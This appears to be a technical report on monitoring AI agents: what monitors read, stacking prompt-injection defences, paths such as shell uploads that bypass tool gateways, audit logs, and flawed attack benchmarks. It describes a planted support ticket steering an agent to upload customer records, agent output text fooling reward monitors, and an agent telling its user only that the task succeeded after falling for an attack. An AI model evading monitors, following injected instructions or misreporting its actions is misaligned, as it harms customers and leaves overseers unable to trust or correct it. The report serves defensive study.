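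A monitor with a rigid rule can get worse by watching more. One of Xu's monitors repeats a request with different data for the other customers and flags any difference in the parts of the reply it watches. Suppose it watches one field, which carries 80% of leaks and never changes without a leak, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. It then starts watching a second field, which carries the other 20% of leaks but also changes in 30% of replies without a leak. Recall rises from 80% to 100%, but the false positive rate rises from 0% to 30%, and balanced accuracy falls to 85%. A perfect monitor would give the second field less weight, or none.

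Even the format of a call can affect the verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, rewrote tool calls as shell commands that a program could convert back exactly, so the monitor lost no information. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard's false positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, while results for StepGuard and the frontier models barely changed. Converting the commands back before the guard read them removed the problem.

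### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier with more and less text before settling on user messages and tool calls. The classifier did worse on the 52 overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. When it was given only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions of any version but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

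When the classifier received only tool calls, nothing in its input authorised a risky call, so it probably blocked more calls of every kind. Its low miss rate therefore doesn't mean that the user's messages were misleading. Comparing the versions at the same false positive rate would show which was better at telling harmful calls from harmless ones, but Anthropic published no figures for the versions it rejected.

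The drop after adding the extra text is harder to reconcile with how a perfect monitor would behave. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Either reason could be true, but Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the comparison can't show which caused the drop. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the messages included the agent's private reasoning. With only 52 cases, a small drop could also be due to chance.

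### Why OpenAI got the opposite result

OpenAI's monitors generally did best when they read the whole record. But even the action-only monitors in its tests received the tool results and the agent's final answer, which Anthropic's classifier does not. The two companies' monitors therefore started with different information, and the companies added different text to it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
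| Question for the monitor | Did the user authorise this action? | Does the run have a particular property, such as cheating or the influence of a hint? |
| Cases | 52 real overeager actions | 13 evaluations, most of them built for the purpose |
| Text added | The agent's messages and tool results | Chain of thought |
| Monitor | A fast two-stage classifier, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when released | GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort |
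| Measure | Misses and wrongly blocked calls | True positive rate × true negative rate |

Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so any explanation of why the results differ is partly inference. The most important difference is probably what the monitor is asked to determine. A monitor checking whether a hint influenced an answer needs a fact that may appear only in the reasoning. Whether a user authorised a deletion depends on what the user said, and the agent's reasoning can add only the agent's opinion about that.

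The kind of text a monitor reads may matter too. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, mentions a few cases from OpenAI's training runs in which text in an agent's final response fooled the monitors. The text seemed intended to fool the model that awarded the training rewards. OpenAI says it puts no direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought. If the messages Anthropic added were mostly written for the user, they may have been more persuasive and less revealing than private reasoning.

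An ideal reader is not harmed by extra text, and a slow, capable monitor should also come closer to that ideal than auto mode's quick first stage does.

Guan and colleagues could not define harmless cases for their process tests, so they set the true negative rate to 1, which means false alarms did not lower a monitor's score in those tests. They also didn't adjust their monitors to a common false positive rate on ordinary traffic, though they expect that rate to be lower than in the tests. A company that lets a monitor interrupt its agents has to give false alarms much more weight than these scores do.

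Other results mostly agree with OpenAI's. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models of an unusual design and found that action-only monitors did much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that a small detector caught 83% of reward hacks at a 5% false positive rate with the full record, but only 8.5% with just tool calls and terminal output. That drop exaggerates the value of the missing text, because the detector relied on that text and the researchers removed it only at test time. An earlier result on similarly reduced records was 44%.

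In the most direct test, Demirkiran and Ernstberger took recorded steps from AgentDojo and AgentHarm and deleted only the agent's explanation of the call under review, leaving the user's request, the history and the call unchanged. On AgentDojo, where the explanation often echoed the planted instruction, deleting it lowered the share of harmless calls that Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly blocked by 3.2 percentage points and didn't change its recall. That share rose for three other monitors, by 3.6 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 5.0 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 11.9 for AgentDoG. Llama also missed more harmful calls.

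Deleting the same text helped one monitor and hurt others. The monitor it helped is the model that auto mode's classifier now uses by default. This supports Anthropic's choice for its own product, although the test used different instructions.

On AgentHarm, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash without the user's request. Removing the agent's explanation did not reduce recall when Gemini had the request, but reduced recall by 4.4 points when Gemini did not have it. The explanation apparently provided information about the agent's purpose that Gemini would otherwise have got from the request. The researchers ran this test only on Gemini, but if the result holds for other models, explanations should be most useful to monitors that never receive the request, such as one attached to a sub-agent.

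### Forecasts as extra information

Some guards add a forecast of what a proposed action will lead to. A model writes the forecast from the task, the history and the action, so it usually contains no new observations. Such a forecast can't make a perfect monitor more accurate if the monitor already has those inputs, but it might help a real monitor notice something it would otherwise have missed.

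*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. The table lists their scores in that order, out of 100, on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks.

| Agent model | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 |
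| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 |

Optional forecasts made two of the four agents slightly less safe. The compulsory check made all four safer on these tasks but used about 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household jobs, however, it raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini and lowered it for the other three agents.

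Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. Replacing the real explanation with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by a further 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so much of the benefit may come from stopping the agent and making it try again, regardless of the forecast's content.

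Some agents treated a forecast as reassurance. In one office task, an agent that had already prepared an action went ahead without further checks after receiving a forecast of zero risk. Real observations didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers ran each of Qwen's proposed actions in a sandbox and reported what happened, its safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts.

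### When one defence changes what the next one reads

Companies often use several defences at once, and an early one may delete or rewrite text that a later monitor needs. This can lower the limit on how well the later monitor can perform, but never raise it.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against prompt injection, alone and in combination, on AgentDojo. With no defence, a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One stack of four defences marked untrusted text, neutralised suspicious passages, checked proposed calls and removed anything that looked like a command. No standard attack succeeded against it, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks (2 of 40). With a lighter pair of defences, which marked the boundaries of outside text and restricted the available tools, the agent completed 77.5% of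 tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers designed attacks for each combination, 8% succeeded against each of the two, so by that measure the larger stack gave no extra protection, although the agent completed far fewer tasks with it.

The researchers attributed 30 of the stack's 38 failures to interactions between defences. In 12 of those, an earlier defence had changed information that a later one used. Keeping a record of where each cleaned passage came from raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no attacks succeeded.

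One case shows how removing tool results, as Anthropic does, can make a monitor block a legitimate action. A user asked an agent to post a message in the Slack channel with the most members. The agent looked up the membership lists and chose the right channel. The monitor checking its calls never received the lists, so it couldn't verify the choice and blocked the message. It made the same mistake when it was the only defence. The message went through in three repeated trials when Chen and colleagues forwarded the lists to the monitor, and was blocked again when they withheld only the lists. Anthropic says its classifier rarely needs tool results. That may be true of coding, where the user often names the target, but it is less likely to be true of tasks where the agent has to look the target up.

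### Combining monitors with different views

A company could also run two separate monitors and combine their verdicts. One would read the user's messages and the tool calls, and the other would read the agent's reasoning. The agent's explanations could then mislead only the second monitor.

Suppose the action monitor catches 60% of harmful runs, the reasoning monitor catches 70%, and each wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs. If their errors are independent, the two simplest ways of combining them give:

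| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either monitor flags | 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% | About 1% |
| Block only if both flag | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | 0.0025% |

Assuming that the two monitors are independent is optimistic. If the reasoning monitor already caught everything the action monitor caught, blocking when either flags would give a recall of only 70%, and the action monitor would add only running costs and perhaps false alarms.

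Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests how much these shared errors can reduce a panel's effective votes. Agreement between monitors can therefore be misleading. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that when models share a consistent error, no contradiction reveals it, and that methods which assume independent errors fail in just those cases.

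These studies mostly concern models that judge the same material. Monitors that read different material might share fewer errors, and Guan and colleagues suggest measuring how much their errors differ and perhaps combining the monitors. Using models from different developers might help too. But monitors with different inputs can still make the same mistake. If the support manager has authorised uploads to partners and the agent never mentions the ticket, both monitors will miss the planted upload, and so would a third monitor given the same input as either of them.

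Combining only the verdicts also loses any connection between the two inputs. If the agent does write that a ticket asked for the customer file, the reasoning monitor may see nothing unusual and the action monitor may judge the upload authorised, so neither flags it. A single monitor that read both texts could notice that an outsider had chosen what to send and where, but it would also read the agent's justification, which could mislead it.

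## What monitoring of plans and reasoning requires in practice

A company that wants one monitor to read both an agent's reasoning and its tool calls needs access to the reasoning, but it can't get the full text for the leading commercial models.

### Who can read the reasoning

Anthropic's API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach its models, never returns the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page from late November 2026, customers can request a summary written by a different model. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless customers request the summary. Customers also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with later requests, and they pay for every token of the full reasoning.

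OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, and Google's *Gemini thinking*, as of September, describe similar arrangements. OpenAI's gpt-oss is different because anyone can download and run it. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host the model to return its raw reasoning by default.

| Model | Reasoning text a customer gets by default | On request |
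|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | None | A summary |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | None | A summary |
| Gemini | None | A summary, which may be empty |
| gpt-oss | The raw text, if the host follows OpenAI's guidance | – |

An intermediary can pass on only the reasoning that the provider sends. OpenRouter gives customers access to many companies' models, and its *Reasoning Tokens* says the service returns reasoning from most of these models but not from some of OpenAI's.

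Access to full reasoning was somewhat wider in October 2025, when Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still listed one older model that returned it, and customers with a rare need for the full reasoning of Claude 4 models could contact the sales team. Anthropic now says it encrypts this text to prevent distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output.

The protection against distillation also restricts some defences. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if a customer's software changes the messages, tools or standing instructions that precede a block of reasoning. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and new accounts on several other models. It would affect defences that hide a planted passage after the agent has reasoned about it, or that withdraw tools partway through a task, as Dongol's fence does. Developers can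 have the API discard the affected reasoning instead, but the agent then continues without it. Anthropic is testing a separate way to add or remove tools during a conversation.

Asking the agent to explain itself may not work either, because the API for several Claude models may refuse a request to reveal internal reasoning in the reply. A factual question, such as which ticket contained the request for the customer records, is probably safer.

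Only three groups can therefore monitor the full reasoning: the model's provider, companies that run an open model themselves, and outside evaluators with special permission. Other companies have to rely on summaries. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas, but most of the evidence that access to reasoning helps monitors comes from tests with the full text. On the support desk, a summary might include the reconciliation but leave out the ticket.

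OpenAI says it monitors all internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including their chains of thought. *Using GPT-6* says the company's systems also check customers' use of Astra for misalignment, and customers can have the alerts sent to their own security systems. But a provider doesn't know which partners a company allows to receive its customer list unless that information is in the conversation.

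### Actions that never reach the monitor

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning must be running to catch harmful intent. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents' activity, but the monitor was not running at the time.

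A running tool-call monitor can still miss an action that takes another route. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and work out which ones a monitor could check from each of several positions. The kernel in the last row is the core of the operating system and handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network.

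| Position of the monitor | Paths it always checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web-based tool servers | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 |
| Gateway in front of all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 |
| Permission system inside the agent software | 5 |
| That permission system plus a gateway | 5 |
| Kernel | 13 |

The gateway's count is low because the gateway reads only messages sent to tool servers. When an agent runs a shell command, its software starts a program on the same machine. That program can open its own internet connection without sending an MCP message. If the support-desk agent could run shell commands, it could send the customer file with an ordinary file-transfer program, and a proxy in front of the upload tool would receive nothing. A permission system inside the agent software could check the command before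 it ran, but would not detect each connection the program opened afterwards.

Monitoring in the kernel covers five paths that monitoring at any other position misses, including jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler for later and programs that keep running after the tool call has ended. However, kernel records contain only file paths and network addresses, and omit the tool used, the contents and the agent's task. They also mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs.

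Toyoda and colleagues tested the positions by replaying the same 15 actions, with no language model involved. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or read credentials. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on each monitor's own log. Before each test, they checked that the monitor was working by sending an action it was supposed to refuse.

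An agent's permission system combined with Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a kernel-level monitor, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, though the researchers didn't test that combination. The table overstates ActPlane's coverage because ActPlane watches only some of the kernel's activity. It was also awkward to install and loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

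The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analysis of the designs. An action counts as checked whenever the monitor evaluates it, even if its decision is wrong.

Blocking direct network connections closes one large gap without a kernel monitor. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this approach for the company's own coding agents, which can reach expected sites, can't reach banned ones, and need approval for unfamiliar ones. These rules wouldn't stop an agent from uploading data to an approved partner's site.

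### What the log has to keep

Security logs usually record that a program started or a file changed, but, as OpenAI points out, they don't show why an agent did it or what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export a log of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI agent uses this log to help OpenAI's security team decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

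To connect a request with an action several steps later, a log also has to record each rewriting and handover in between. It should contain:

- the user's original request, word for word, and the user's identity
- the source of each later instruction, including who wrote it and which tool returned it
- every version of the plan, and any summary that replaced earlier text
- each order to a sub-agent, exactly as the orchestrator sent it
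- each resulting tool call, with its arguments, its result and the monitor's decision

Each log entry needs a number and links to the entries it came from. In tests by Toyoda and colleagues, each tool call carried an identifier that the monitor copied into its own record, which let the researchers match the record to the call. A company could use the same method to combine logs from its agent software, proxies and sub-agents.

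The agent software should record the sources, because a model can be wrong about where it got an idea. The software knows everything the model had in its input when it wrote a plan, but not which part led to a particular step. A cautious rule gives the plan the lowest trust level of anything in that input:

trust(plan) = min { trust(x) : x is in the model's input }

If the manager's request has a trust level of 1 and an outsider's ticket has 0, any plan the agent writes after reading the ticket gets 0. This rule always treats the planted ticket as a possible source of the plan. But on a support desk, it would soon mark every plan as untrusted, including a plan to answer an ordinary complaint.

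The software can narrow this down by searching the log for the first appearance of an important value, such as a recipient or folder. This works when the agent copies the value exactly, and may fail when the agent rewords it. In the support-desk case, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Content | Written by | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work through the open tickets and resolve what you can | Support manager | – |
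| 2 | Plan, version 1: read the tickets, look up accounts, reply | Planner | 1 |
| 3 | Ticket: an invoice complaint, then a request to send customer records to an outside folder | Unverified outside sender | Ticket tool, called under 2 |
| 4 | Plan, version 2: adds "partner reconciliation: prepare the customer file and share it" | Planner | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Export call: customer database, all active accounts | Orchestrator | 4 |
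| 6 | Order: upload the reconciliation file to the partner folder | Orchestrator | 4, 5 |
| 7 | Upload call: file from entry 5, destination folder first named in entry 3 | Sub-agent | 6 |

A monitor that receives the upload call can follow the links back to entry 3 and find that an unverified outsider chose the folder. It doesn't have to work out what "partner reconciliation" means. If the manager were stealing the list, the folder would first appear in entry 1. If an overeager agent had found the folder in a company directory, the log would show that no one had asked for the upload.

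The log can't decide whether a real partner is entitled to the file, so the company still needs a rule for that.

People may also have trouble reading some entries. OpenAI warns in its guide to GPT-6 that messages between agents may contain spacing and grammar errors, and suggests an instruction to make them legible. Davies and Bearman mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed plain-language versions of sub-agents' reasoning beside the original text. If a company stores a cleaned-up version, it should keep the original too, because cleaning up the text rewrites it again.

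### Storing sensitive text

A log this complete is a target for theft. It contains customers' complaints, the results of database searches and perhaps passwords that the agent came across. The logged reasoning can add private details that never appear in the agent's answer. Davies and Bearman note that reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that is not in the final output.

Anthropic limits this risk on several recent models by making each block of encrypted reasoning usable only by the account that created it, or by linked accounts. Someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't recover the reasoning through an unlinked account. But this doesn't protect readable summaries that a company stores itself.

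The log doesn't need a copy of everything. For the exported customer file, it could record the file's location, the number of rows and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the contents. An investigator could use the fingerprint to confirm that the agent uploaded the same file it had exported. If the company later deleted the file, though, an investigator couldn't tell from the fingerprint which customers were in it. The log does need the full text of instructions, because their exact wording is the evidence.

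A customer may not be able to choose how long the provider keeps data. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says some of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.1, require data to be kept for 30 days unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. This gives the provider time to investigate misuse, but it may rule out those models for companies whose contracts forbid outside storage.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

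A monitor can check each action before it happens, or read the record afterwards. Checking first can prevent harm but delays every action it covers. If each check takes one second, a task with 300 checked calls takes five minutes longer.

Reviewing before every call also costs more if the monitor rereads the whole record each time. If each of those 300 steps adds 500 tokens, one review at the end reads 150,000 tokens, while a full review before every call reads about 22.6 million, or 150 times as many. Providers charge less for recently processed text, and short notes like ShadowMem's reduce how much the monitor reads, but the difference is still a strong reason to review some actions later.

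The main reason to check first is that some actions can't be undone. A company could compare the expected benefit with the cost:

check first if p × r × L > c + f × b

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, r is the monitor's recall, and L is the loss that a later review couldn't reverse. c is the loss from running the check and waiting for it, f is the false positive rate, and b is the loss from wrongly blocking an action.

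Suppose one upload in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor catches 70% of harmful uploads, and a leaked customer list costs $1 million. Checking each upload then has an expected benefit of $700. If a check costs one cent, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.5% of uploads at $50 each, the expected cost is 26 cents per upload. For an edit to a file with saved earlier versions, the irreversible loss might be $5. At the same rates, the expected benefit would be about a third of a cent, so reviewing the edit later would make more sense. These figures are invented, and a real company would find it especially hard to estimate how often uploads are harmful.

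Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex checks actions that would leave the sandbox. To stop an agent from trying one route after another, it interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but Auto-review checks it again and may still deny it.

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reads their reasoning and reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, which adds that a faster version might eventually check actions before they happen. A damaged file may still be restorable after a 30-minute delay, but an uploaded customer list can't be recalled by then. Auto mode and Auto-review can block an action but don't read the agent's private reasoning, so none of these systems uses the full reasoning to stop an upload before it happens.

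The monitoring OpenAI provides to customers has the same timing problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. The API has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI advises customers to keep the relevant tool calls and records, and to have someone check what the agent did against the intended work.

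A company could also use Cordon's method to hold back only the riskiest effects. The support desk could let the agent read tickets and draft replies freely, hold any export or upload until it has been checked against the log, and review the rest later.

### Testing whether the defence works

Before relying on a defence, a company needs to know that the test exposed it to attacks. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt injection benchmark and the harness, or test software, that ran it. The harness inserted an attack only if the description of where to put it matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it skipped the attack without warning and still counted the run as an attack. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent.

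An error like this can make a useless defence look effective. If the other four attacks all succeeded and nothing replaced the missing ones, the defence would appear to have stopped 91% of attacks. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, a crude default attack replaced the missing ones, so most of the results came from repeating one attack.

The harness also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if it did so for the user's own task. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by also checking the arguments of each call. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%, or from 56 runs to 3. The original method exaggerated the danger, and it could also exaggerate the value of a defence. A monitor that blocked every database query would appear to prevent 56 successful attacks, when only 3 of the attacks had succeeded.

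Other errors affected how ordinary work was measured. The harness counted failures against the defences when they were caused by files missing from the test environment. One model never produced a valid tool call, which would have made it look perfectly secure even though it couldn't do anything.

The benchmark's reported attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected harness, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, even though the model read the planted text in 41 of them. With only 43 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, and nobody adapted the attacks to the model, so this result doesn't prove that the model is safe. Shaw audited only one benchmark, which isn't enough to establish how common these errors are.

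Shaw's harness stops before a run if it can't place the attack where the agent will read it. It gives each test its own files and database, defines success by the arguments of a call, and saves every call and decision along with the software versions. A company could use the same checks to test a monitor of plans or reasoning. The company would also need to confirm that the monitor received the plan, since a monitor given empty input might approve everything without reporting an error.

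Even a correct test harness needs enough attacks to compare defences. Shaw calculated that detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks with the defence and 62 without it. Without a defence, GPT-5.6 Terra fell for only one of 43 attacks, so the test couldn't reliably rank the defences. A model that judged each tool call missed that attack. The failure rate on ordinary tasks was also higher with this model, at 11.5% compared with 7.7%, though the difference may be due to chance. When the agent fell for the attack in the undefended runs, it told the user only that the ordinary task had succeeded, so a test can't rely on the agent's final message to detect harm.

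### What developers could publish

Most customers can't test a provider's reasoning monitor because they can't read its input. Davies and Bearman propose five things that developers should report about their models:

| Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access and design | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outside evaluators |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning |
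| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Uplift | The monitor's results with actions alone, reasoning alone and both |

They restrict raw reasoning to evaluators, governments and accredited researchers because it could help competitors or reveal dangerous information. Developers have already shared it in at least one case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received raw chains of thought from the companies in its pilot assessment of AI risks.

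Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three as fully reporting uplift and partly reporting the other four. The companies use different tests and definitions, so a customer can't use the results to rank their models. Common tests would make comparison easier but would also give developers a fixed target to train for. Davies and Bearman therefore specify what to report and leave the choice of test to each developer.

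Publishing a poor monitorability result doesn't make the model easier to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and released the model anyway. The report at least gave customers and outside researchers a reason to look for other safeguards.

Whether a monitor checks all the relevant activity is outside the scope of Davies and Bearman's proposal. Toyoda and colleagues suggest that companies that sell monitors could fill this gap by publishing which paths their products check, with results confirmed by a kernel sensor. A buyer could then find out before installing a gateway that it would miss an upload from the shell.
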